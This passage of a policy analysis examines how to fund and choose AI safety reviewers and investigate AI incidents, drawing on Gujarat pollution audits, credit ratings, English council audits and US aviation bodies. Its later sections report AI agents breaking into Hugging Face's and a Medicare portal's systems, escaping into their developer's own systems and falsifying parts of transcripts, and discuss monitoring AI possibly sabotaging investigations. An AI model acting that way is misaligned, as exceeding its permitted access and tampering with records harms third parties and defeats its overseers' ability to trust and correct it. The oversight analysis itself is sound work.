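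Courts have imposed only small fines. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* reports that the first three directors convicted of identity offences, in September 2026, were fined between £80 and £307 before costs and surcharges. The Insolvency Service brought those cases. In a further 131 convictions for failing to file annual statements, where an unverified identity made the offence worse, fines totalled £32,745, an average of about £250. A frontier developer would hardly notice fines of this size. McKernon and colleagues would set fines as a percentage of annual turnover, or as a daily amount until the developer complies.

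The National Audit Office's *Reforms to Companies House* describes a review of whether the reforms are making the register more accurate and useful. That is a better test than Companies House's target of at least 225,000 actions against abuse in 2026–27, which it could meet by correcting many minor errors.

Companies House runs another register that relies less on fines. Foreign companies that own land in the UK must disclose who ultimately benefits from it. Until they do, they cannot easily sell, lease or borrow against the land. By March 2026, 33,140 had registered. The agency had issued 445 penalty notices worth £23 million for failing to register, but had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them.

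Hadfield's plan for AI relies on a similar restriction. Business customers would face penalties for using a model without checking its registration, which their software could perhaps do automatically each time it called the model. This would give developers a commercial reason to register, including foreign companies that a national regulator might struggle to fine. But a developer that uses a model only internally could ignore the restriction because it has no customers to refuse the model, just as a landowner who never wants to sell or borrow can ignore the British one. For those models, the registrar would need inspection powers, information from computing providers, or fines large enough to deter evasion.

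## Choosing and paying the reviewers

A registrar can show that Dunmore's entry is complete and agrees with its cloud invoices, but a reviewer has to judge whether Dunmore's safety case is sound. If Dunmore chooses and pays that reviewer, review firms gain from being known as lenient. They can also win work by charging less, which is easiest for a firm that skips some of the testing.

The best evidence on how to remove this conflict comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

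### Auditing in Gujarat before the experiment

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and sent a report to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

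The scheme had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm could lose its certificate for a false report, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

But the plants chose and paid the auditors. The average reported price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees, or $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

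### The experiment

The study covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that the researchers found eligible for this kind of audit. They randomly placed 233 in a treatment group and left the other 240 under the old system. For the treatment group they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
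- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, the pool paid more for accurate work.

The bonus depended on the gap between the auditor's readings and the back-checks. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-checks, a measure of how widely they varied. They averaged these gaps for water and for air, then combined them:

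Δ = (Δ_water + Δ_air) / 2

A score of zero meant that the auditor matched the back-checks on average. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee therefore stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reports with measurements in both groups. The table is calculated from their estimates for all pollutants combined.

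| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Under the old system, auditors placed 73 per cent of readings for particles in chimney smoke between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, where a plant would look legal but not unusually clean. Back-checks found only 19 per cent of readings in that range and 59 per cent above the limit.

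Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the plants where the pool paid them. This makes it unlikely that the reform had simply attracted more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the other group. J-PAL, the research network that ran the project, gives this as a 28 per cent reduction in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It warned of closure or cut off electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where the excess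 was below half the limit, so mainly the dirtiest plants had reason to fear an honest report. The size of the average effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

The reform improved the reviewers but did not get more plants to file audits. Roughly three in ten filed none in a given year, with or without it. Some of these plants had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others risked a penalty.

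### Why the pool cannot take the credit

Plants in the treatment group received the whole package because there were too few to test each part separately. The parts also depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass it back to the plant as a discount. Back-checks do little if plants still pick their auditors, since a reputation for leniency would attract clients. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of taking measurements.

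There is some evidence on two of the parts, the bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution at treatment plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. The researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else could have changed then, but the timing suggests that the bonus had an effect. Firms also seem to have reported more accurately at plants under the old system after a recent back-check. The study does not isolate the effect of the central pool. The pool's money came from research funds, so the study did not test a levy on the plants either.

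More frequent inspections did not significantly reduce pollution in the early results of a second trial, which the team reported to its funder in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). Government inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of two, and cited more violations. Duflo and colleagues suggest that plant operators were not very worried by an inspection because any penalty was still several steps away.

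### What happened to the reform

The Gujarat regulator's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012, but they had to wait for the High Court, which had created the scheme. The changes took effect in January 2015. From then on, software assigned auditors to plants, so that neither the regulator's staff nor the auditors could influence the assignments. According to J-PAL, the plants pay a fixed fee for the audit.

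The board did not adopt the back-checks, which would have shown whether the reforms it did adopt were still working. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which had funded the study, found that officials were still reading audit reports at their desks instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie thinks a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain the delay.

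Random assignment lasted for several years. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) records that the board would allot auditors "through randomization" for 2020–21. But CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report by India's national audit office, found failings when it examined 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. Only six calculated the plant's total emissions to air, five of those calculations were wrong, and the board had not asked the auditors for the missing figures. Some readings disagreed with the board's own inspections, and the public could not see the reports. CAG concluded that these failings defeated the scheme's purpose.

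These were mostly large sites such as power stations and refineries, while the experiment had covered small and medium-sized plants, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Pollution also varies from day to day, which could account for some of the disagreements. The regulator's lack of staff, which limits how much use it can make of independent audits, is easier to document. The state abolished 223 of its posts in 2018, and 105 of the remaining 513 were vacant in March 2021.

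Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the Gujarat model but did not adopt it. Neither had an existing body of auditors or a court order to support the change. In August 2025 the national government issued the Environment Audit Rules, which assign auditors to projects at random and bar them from examining their own work or accepting gifts (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also list audits assigned by the company itself among an auditor's tasks, which fits poorly with random assignment. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs repeat audits and a pooled fee, so that the audited company does not pay the auditor directly.

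### Credit ratings after 2008

American regulators considered a similar change after the financial crisis but did not make it. Companies that issue bonds usually choose and pay the agencies that rate them. Before 2008, agencies gave high ratings to many securities built from risky mortgages. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that link agencies' ratings to their business interests. Griffin and Tang found that an agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

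In May 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign an agency to rate each new security of this kind. The final Dodd-Frank Act instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study the idea first. Its December 2012 report set out the arguments and recommended a round table, which took place the following May. The SEC later tightened its rules on conflicts of interest, including by requiring agencies to separate sales staff from analysts, but issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities.

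Assigning work to rating agencies is difficult because a rating is an opinion about the future, and the board has to decide which agencies are good enough. If it spreads the work evenly, a careless agency does as well as a careful one. In Gujarat, a college could check a reading by measuring the same chimney a few days later. Reviews of AI contain both measurements and forecasts. A second team can rerun a test on Osprey 2, but no back-check can confirm a yearly risk of one in ten million.

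### English councils and their missing audits

A public body, the Audit Commission, appointed English councils' auditors from 1983 until the government abolished it in 2015. This was an exception to the pattern Duflo and colleagues described in 2013, when they wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor. After the abolition, councils could choose their own auditors or let a central company, Public Sector Audit Appointments (PSAA), do it for them. Nearly all chose PSAA, which appoints a private firm to each council, sets the scale of fees, collects the money and pays the firms.

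This arrangement gives councils little power over their auditors, and yet the audits stopped arriving on time.

| Accounts for | Deadline for the audited accounts | Audits finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | July 2019 | 57% |
| 2019–20 | November 2020 | 45% |
| 2020–21 | September 2021 | 9% |
| 2021–22 | November 2022 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | September 2023 | 1% |

By the end of September 2023, 918 audits were outstanding. Low fees were one cause. PSAA's first contracts cut the scale of fees by 23 per cent for 2018–19, after earlier reductions. Sir Tony Redmond, who reviewed the system for the government in 2020, calculated that fees were at least 25 per cent too low for the work required. Only a handful of firms wanted the contracts, and they were short of people who understood council accounts. After failures at private companies, the audit regulator was also demanding more work on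 the value of property and pensions. Some councils produced poor accounts, the pandemic slowed everyone down, and each late audit delayed the next.

PSAA's next contracts raised total fees by about 150 per cent. The government set a deadline of December 2024 for all accounts up to 2022–23, and in hundreds of cases auditors met it by declaring that they could not give an opinion. The government also announced a new Local Audit Office to take over appointments and contracts.

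Nobody has shown that central appointment caused the delays, since councils that hired their own auditors would have faced the same shortage. But a central buyer can push down prices across a whole market. Gujarat's plants had paid too little for a proper audit because they did not want one. English councils also paid too little, even though their system had removed most of that motive.

### The rules for AI reviewers

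In California, the developer chooses the auditor and agrees the fee, but AB 1405 regulates the auditor's other connections with the developer. Mondaq explains that a registered auditor must refuse an audit if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. The auditor also may not evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit.

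The auditor's report must state whether the developer followed its own safety standards, how it should correct any deficiencies, and what limited the audit. If Dunmore withheld its training logs, the auditor could record this as a limitation, but the report goes to Dunmore, which already knows it withheld them.

Under SB 813, the funding disclosures in a verification organisation's annual report could help outsiders see whether it relies on one developer. The law also directs the agency that approves these organisations to avoid duplicated work by accepting audits done to meet similar requirements elsewhere. This would save scarce experts' time, although the agency would need to ask who chose the earlier auditor.

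Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to Gujarat's old system, because developers will hire their own auditors for the compulsory yearly audits. The act bans financial conflicts of interest, but the ban can hardly cover the audit fee. Compulsory yearly audits also provide reliable income, so an auditor has more to lose by offending a client than it would in a single voluntary job. Illinois does have one safeguard that Gujarat lacked. Developers must publish a redacted report, which would make it difficult for an auditor to hide that it had approved a model shortly before a disaster. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets with few firms, but they cite recent American financial history as evidence that reputation is not enough without oversight.

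Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to accepting them. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could have noticed Dunmore's extra training in June, months before an annual auditor arrived. But a company can easily obstruct an evaluator who needs its permission to enter the building and log in each morning, and the evaluator may come to see its staff as colleagues.

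The table shows who holds each power. For the embedded evaluators it gives the position under a voluntary pledge, which a contract could change.

| Reviewer | Selects | Pays | Grants access | Can dismiss | Controls publication | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California registered auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer. The state can also remove the auditor from its register | Developer receives the report | Register due by 1 December 2027 |
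| California verification organisation | Developer, from a state-approved list | Developer | Developer | Developer. The state can also suspend its approval | Developer receives findings. The organisation reports yearly on its methods and funding | Criteria for approval due by 1 May 2027 |
| Illinois auditor | Developer | Developer | Developer, under a legal duty to have the audit | Developer | Developer publishes a summary and a redacted report | First audits due from 2028 |
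| Embedded evaluator | Company | Open to agreement | Company | Company | Open to agreement | Pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI, without legal force |

The two pledges could produce reviews before any of the state laws requires one. An outsider could judge the pledges by whether each company names its evaluators and publishes their contract, including the terms on what the evaluators may see, what they may say without permission and how the company can remove them. California's November proposals would go further by letting the state assign evaluations.

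### A levy on five developers

Suppose a legislature creates a central pool for five developers, including Dunmore, so that they don't pay their reviewers directly. Each developer needs six specialists for a year, and each specialist costs $1 million, Thomas's benchmark for a leading AI engineer. The other figures are invented.

| Item | Calculation | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Review teams | 5 developers × 6 specialists × $1 million | $30 million |
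| Computing and secure offices | 5 developers × $2 million | $10 million |
| Back-checks | 4 specialists × $1 million | $4 million |
| Administration | | $1 million |
| Reserve | | $5 million |
| Total | | $50 million |

The table compares three ways the pool can divide this bill: equal shares, shares in proportion to revenue, and a formula that raises half the money by each method.

| Developer | Revenue | Equal shares | By revenue | Half and half |
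|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| B | $30 billion | $10 million | $15 million | $12.5 million |
| C | $6 billion | $10 million | $3 million | $6.5 million |
| D | $3 billion | $10 million | $1.5 million | $5.75 million |
| Dunmore | $1 billion | $10 million | $0.5 million | $5.25 million |

Equal shares would cost Dunmore 1 per cent of its revenue and company A less than 0.02 per cent. A levy based on revenue is easier on small companies, but company A would then supply 60 per cent of the pool's income. If company A refused to pay, or persuaded legislators to cut its rate, the pool could lose the money for almost four of its five reviews.

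No formula removes this dependence. With five payers, at least one must contribute 20 per cent or more, which is above the 10 or 15 per cent at which auditors usually start to worry about a single client. The protection has to come from statute, which could make the levy compulsory, fix the formula for several years and require payment before the reviews begin. The pool could also build a reserve equal to the largest contribution. If it saved $5 million a year, this would take two years under equal shares, four under the mixed formula and six under the revenue-based formula.

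A charge for each model would be worse, because the pool's income would depend on the number of releases and developers would have a reason to register several models as one. A discount for clean findings would bring back the original conflict of interest, since reviewers would know that a harsh report raised the developer's bill.

The size of the fee matters as much as its source. In this example a review costs $8 million. If joint lobbying of the legislature by the developers left the pool able to pay only $5 million, reviewers would have to test less, take longer or turn down the work, as in England. The pool could guard against this by publishing an independent estimate of what a review costs, next to what it pays.

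### Assigning and rotating the experts

The pool would employ or hire 34 specialists, about a tenth of the field if there are 300 in all. Assigning them at random would stop Dunmore from choosing a lenient team. But a pool for frontier AI might have only four firms, compared with 42 audit firms in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, so Dunmore could get to know all of them. If the pool drew a firm at random every year, each would have a one-in-four chance of reviewing Dunmore next time, so a lenient firm could expect little reward in future reviews. It could still hope for other work from Dunmore, such as consulting, unless the pool banned this.

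Changing reviewers often also uses up expert time. If a team needs three months to learn a developer's systems, rotating every year would use 7.5 of the 30 specialist working years available annually, at a cost of $7.5 million. Rotating every three years would use an average of 2.5 a year, saving $5 million, as much as the pool adds to its reserve each year. Duflo and colleagues likewise suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor has to invest in understanding a client. A three-year term would suit AI if Dunmore could not end it early. Dunmore could ask the pool to replace a reviewer who leaked secrets, but the pool would decide.

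Back-checks can make the longer term safer. With only five reviews a year, sampling claims within every review would reveal more than repeating one review in full. Suppose each team tests 50 claims and the back-checkers repeat 10 of them, the same 20 per cent as in Gujarat. If a team has misreported five of the 50, the sample would have about a 69 per cent chance of including at least one of the five.

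An accuracy bonus is harder to copy. In Gujarat, the auditor and the back-checker used the same standard procedure to measure a physical quantity. Two AI reviewers who run the same weak test will agree and both be wrong. A reviewer who finds a danger that the back-checker misses would look inaccurate and lose money for doing better work. The pool could limit the bonus to tests with a settled procedure and ask a panel to examine disagreements on other tests.

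The wording of a conflict-of-interest rule greatly affects how many experts are eligible to review. Suppose 120 of the 300 specialists worked for the five developers in the past year, 24 at each. A rule like California's, which bars people from reviewing matters they recently handled at the same developer, would exclude at most 24 from any one review and leave at least 276. A rule that barred everyone who had recently worked for any developer would leave 180 and exclude many of those who know best how frontier models are trained. But the narrower rule would let an engineer from company A examine Dunmore, a competitor, so the pool would also have to stop reviewers from taking Dunmore's secrets back to their old employer.

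## Investigating incidents

A central pool can assign Dunmore a reviewer long before an incident. After an agent running on Osprey 2 reaches another company's server, someone has to establish what happened. The office that receives the incident report seems the obvious choice, since it already knows the company.

A regulator that investigates an incident may have contributed to it. In Dunmore's case, the regulator allowed the March release on condition of extra monitoring. If that monitoring was too weak to catch the agent in August, the regulator's own staff would have to criticise the regulator for the investigation to be honest. People also withhold information from a regulator that can impose fines, because they fear punishment. The engineer who flagged odd traffic in July knows a good deal, but sharing it could expose a manager, the company and perhaps the engineer to a penalty.

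*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that government recipients of safety information need: secure storage, technical competence, the authority and resources to act, and independence. Authority and independence conflict after an accident, because an office with authority to act may have to investigate its own actions. The United States avoids this conflict in aviation by dividing the work among three bodies.

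### Aviation's three bodies

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes safety rules, certifies aircraft and pilots, and runs air traffic control. It can ground a type of aircraft, fine an airline or revoke a pilot's licence. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and has none of these powers. It began in 1967 with administrative ties to the same department, but Congress cut them in a 1974 law, reasoning that an investigator must be completely separate from government agencies because it has to examine their conduct.

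Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. NTSB investigators can enter the site, copy documents and summon witnesses, and a court can enforce the summons. Congress barred the use of the board's report as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though the underlying facts remain available.

The board uses the expertise of the companies it investigates. It invites the manufacturer, the airline and the unions to join as "parties" under its direction, but excludes their lawyers and insurers. The FAA also takes part. None of them helps decide the probable cause. In a 2000 study of the board, the research organisation RAND warned that parties facing large lawsuits have a conflict of interest. A body investigating AI incidents would have the same problem, because it would need help from the developer's engineers, who understand its systems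 best.

NASA's role grew out of a failed attempt by the FAA to collect reports of near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier and warned their colleagues, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed. The FAA started a programme for reporting near misses in 1975 and promised not to punish most people who used it. Pilots and controllers distrusted the promise because the same agency could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has expertise in aviation but cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

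NASA removes names and identifying details from these reports. FAA regulations forbid the FAA to use them for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a person who reported it to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must have been inadvertent and the person's first in five years.

| Body | What it can compel | Protection for people who give information | Where the information goes |
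|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Compliance with safety rules, through orders, fines and loss of licences | Limited, outside special voluntary programmes | Its own enforcement staff, and the NTSB after an accident |
| NTSB | Evidence and testimony, but no changes to safety | Courts cannot use its reports in damages claims | A public report, with recommendations. The transportation secretary must answer those sent to the department within 90 days |
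| NASA | Nothing | Removal of names, and relief from most penalties | Alerts to the FAA and others, and a public database. Reports of accidents and crimes go to the authorities with names attached |

NASA now receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. The NTSB has long said that recipients adopt about four in five of its recommendations. Neither figure measures safety directly. Pilots have a reason to report even trivial mistakes, because a report protects them, and the adoption rate counts easy recommendations the same as hard ones.

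On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The accident shows why the FAA should not investigate its own system. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*, the NTSB blamed the collision partly on a helicopter route too close to a runway and an overloaded control tower, both the FAA's responsibility. The Army's failure to tell pilots about instrument errors and the FAA's failure to carry out earlier recommendations on avoiding collisions also contributed.

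The FAA already had access to data showing the danger. In its preliminary report, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these, they were much closer. Collecting reports does little good unless somebody analyses them and acts on the findings.

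Adopting the recommendations has taken longer than making them. The final report contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to a March statement by the NTSB (2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *Aviation Safety Bill to Address Factors in DCA Crash* presented the ALERT Act as an answer to all 50. In a letter released on 26 February, the NTSB (2026) objected that the bill would not carry out many of them, including one to require a collision-warning technology. By late March the sponsors had revised the bill to require action by the FAA and two government departments. But some recommendations were still open in July, when the NTSB's chair issued another statement about them.

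### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government created a similar investigator for computer security but gave it much less protection. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security established it in February 2022. A senior department official chaired it. The other members came from government agencies and technology companies and kept their normal jobs. The board could not compel anyone to testify or hand over documents.

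Biden's order required the board to start with the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian spies broke into several agencies, including the Department of Homeland Security. The board instead reviewed a flaw in widely used software. There may have been good reasons for this, but a board outside the department would have avoided the suspicion that officials did not want to examine their own defences.

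The board had no subpoena power when it concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented a Chinese intrusion into government officials' email and that the company's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had cooperated with the review, but another company could have refused. Homeland Security asked Congress in 2023 to establish the board in law and give it limited subpoena power, but Congress did not do so.

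On 20 January 2025 the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including this board. The members had not finished reviewing Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. NTSB members have more protection because a statute fixes their terms, though President Trump dismissed one, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The NTSB kept its staff, powers and open investigations.

Senator Edward Markey has proposed a replacement that would be closer to the NTSB. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, his bill would create a five-member board that has subpoena power, must publish its findings and has no regulatory duties. The board would examine major incidents and failures of government oversight, and would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, which NASA does for aviation. Combining investigations with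 near-miss reporting may be acceptable because the board could not punish anyone, but a person who reports a near miss might still worry about being subpoenaed later.

### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

No standing investigator was available when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, so OpenAI chose its own investigators. According to OpenAI (2026), its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped to check OpenAI's account of what the agents had done on the affected networks. OpenAI also brought in two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the models' behaviour. Two METR employees and a Redwood scientist did this work.

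OpenAI determined much of the investigation's scope. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the company set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had already published for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI had investigated the incident properly.

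The chosen dates also left out the agents' earlier activity in May and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that this later intrusion was probably more important for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

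#### What they could see

The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, starting on the evening of 29 July, ten days after the company detected suspicious activity. They could read the logs only in OpenAI's offices. They began with about 80 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI soon supplied about 200 more, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents used to communicate.

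The investigators did not discover the gaps in this evidence until a second visit, when they traced a sample of messages to the agents that had written them and found that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated this with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. The company then invited the team back for a third visit and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. By the end, the investigators believed they had slightly more than 90 per cent of the activity on the message board. Cotra told The Indian Express that the team discovered some of the main facts about how the agents had organised themselves only on its last day.

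The access was generous for a voluntary review, and OpenAI expanded it twice. But the investigators had to ask the company for each set of data. They could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They interviewed nine researchers, none of whom had a legal duty to answer.

Some evidence from before the attack was harder to obtain. OpenAI had cleared the agents' earlier message board on 6 July while repairing a shared service, before its leaders understood why the board mattered. The company says it preserved the old service's storage, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

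#### Who paid, and who did the reading

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits for the company's models. For three investigators over six days, that is about $22,000 of computing per person per day. An engineer earning Thomas's benchmark of $1 million a year costs about $4,000 per working day. Without the credits, computing would have been by far the largest expense, so a ban on fees does not make an investigator financially independent.

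The investigators needed this computing because the transcripts were too long for people to read in the time available. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that the team did not notice for some time. Its summaries also tended to adopt the attacking agents' own view of their actions, which could make malicious acts seem harmless.

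The researchers did not catch the model lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they warned that relying on AI could weaken the investigation. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects it to become a real concern. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, and the team could not rule out tampering it had missed.

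#### What they could publish

The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work without OpenAI's permission, but the company could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report had more than 100 direct excerpts from the models' written reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

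They kept one useful safeguard, a statement at the front about whether OpenAI had removed anything important without the report saying so. They stated that it had not, but this covers only their conclusions on the seven questions. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley accused OpenAI of redacting many important details and demanded answers to 16 questions (Business Standard, *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026).

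METR also faced the pressure Brundage and colleagues describe to stay on good terms with developers. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this pressure, and the fear of discouraging future invitations, influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An NTSB investigator has less reason to worry about upsetting an airline, because the airline cannot decline the next investigation.

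OpenAI's reports cover the missed warnings that the outside investigation excluded. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that staff noticed unauthorised activity in May, and the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced the alert to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems.

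OpenAI concedes that some of these early signs could have led to a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. So the job of establishing who knew what, and whether they should have acted, stayed mainly with the company.

### A delay in Australia

An investigation cannot start until someone reports the incident. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, at least 72 days after the access and at least ten days after the discovery.

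A reporting deadline that runs from discovery, like those in the American state laws, can shorten only the second delay. Shortening the first requires better monitoring, and a strict deadline could give a careless developer a reason not to look. A regulator could therefore require every incident report to state when the event happened and when the developer discovered it, and investigate long gaps between the two dates. Evidence can be lost during these delays. If a portal's operator kept access logs for 60 days, the June records would have been deleted before a notice arrived in September.

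Laws may also not cover the model involved. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies to models on the market, while OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available, accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents involved. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether the duty applied, and an investigator should not have to wait until that is settled.

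### Minimum powers for an AI investigator

METR wants developers to keep systematic records of such incidents, and it wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access it thinks they need, including the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data. A standing investigator would also need legal powers, because the 2026 review depended on OpenAI's consent at almost every stage. At a minimum, it should be able to:

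- open an investigation on its own initiative, including into models used only inside a company
- order a developer to preserve logs, messages and model versions as soon as an incident comes to light
- choose the dates and questions it will examine
- copy evidence to its own secure premises, run the models, and compel documents and testimony through a court
- analyse the evidence with its own computers and with models from a developer that was not involved
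- publish its findings after hearing the developer's objections, and decide what to redact
- require a written answer to each recommendation within a fixed time

Some of these powers carry risks. To run the model that attacked Hugging Face, an investigator would need a facility more secure than the one the model had escaped, and copies of the weights would give spies another target. The law could let the investigator run its own examination of the weights at the developer's site and remove only the logs and documents it needs. If the developer objected to publishing a dangerous detail, a judge with security clearance could decide whether to publish it.

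The investigator should not be able to fine anyone. An enforcement office could still obtain the original logs itself, but it should not be able to use what an employee told the safety investigator against that employee, unless the employee lied or caused harm deliberately. This protection may weaken an enforcer's case, but for AI it is probably still worthwhile, because investigators need to learn why staff ignored a warning before another company makes the same mistake.

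Confidential reporting would be harder to arrange for frontier AI than for aviation. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a description of an unusual test at one of five frontier developers might identify the company and even the team. The body receiving such reports could publish only summaries that combine several cases, or delay publication until the details no longer identify anyone. It could also accept reports of near misses too minor to meet the law's definition of an incident, such as the odd traffic that Dunmore's engineer noticed in July.

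### Whether to create one

A standing investigator could start within hours and would remember earlier cases. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents across major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Each developer sees mainly its own incidents, so an outsider with access to all of them is more likely to notice a pattern. Other industries have accepted such access despite their trade secrets. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, told The Indian Express that if outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, they should be able to examine AI developers' systems too.

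An investigator would also compete with reviewers for the field's few specialists, and serious incidents may be too irregular to keep a large staff busy. The NTSB has steady work because Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the country, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. In a separate submission, it requested $145 million and 445 full-time posts for 2026 to cover aviation and other forms of transport.

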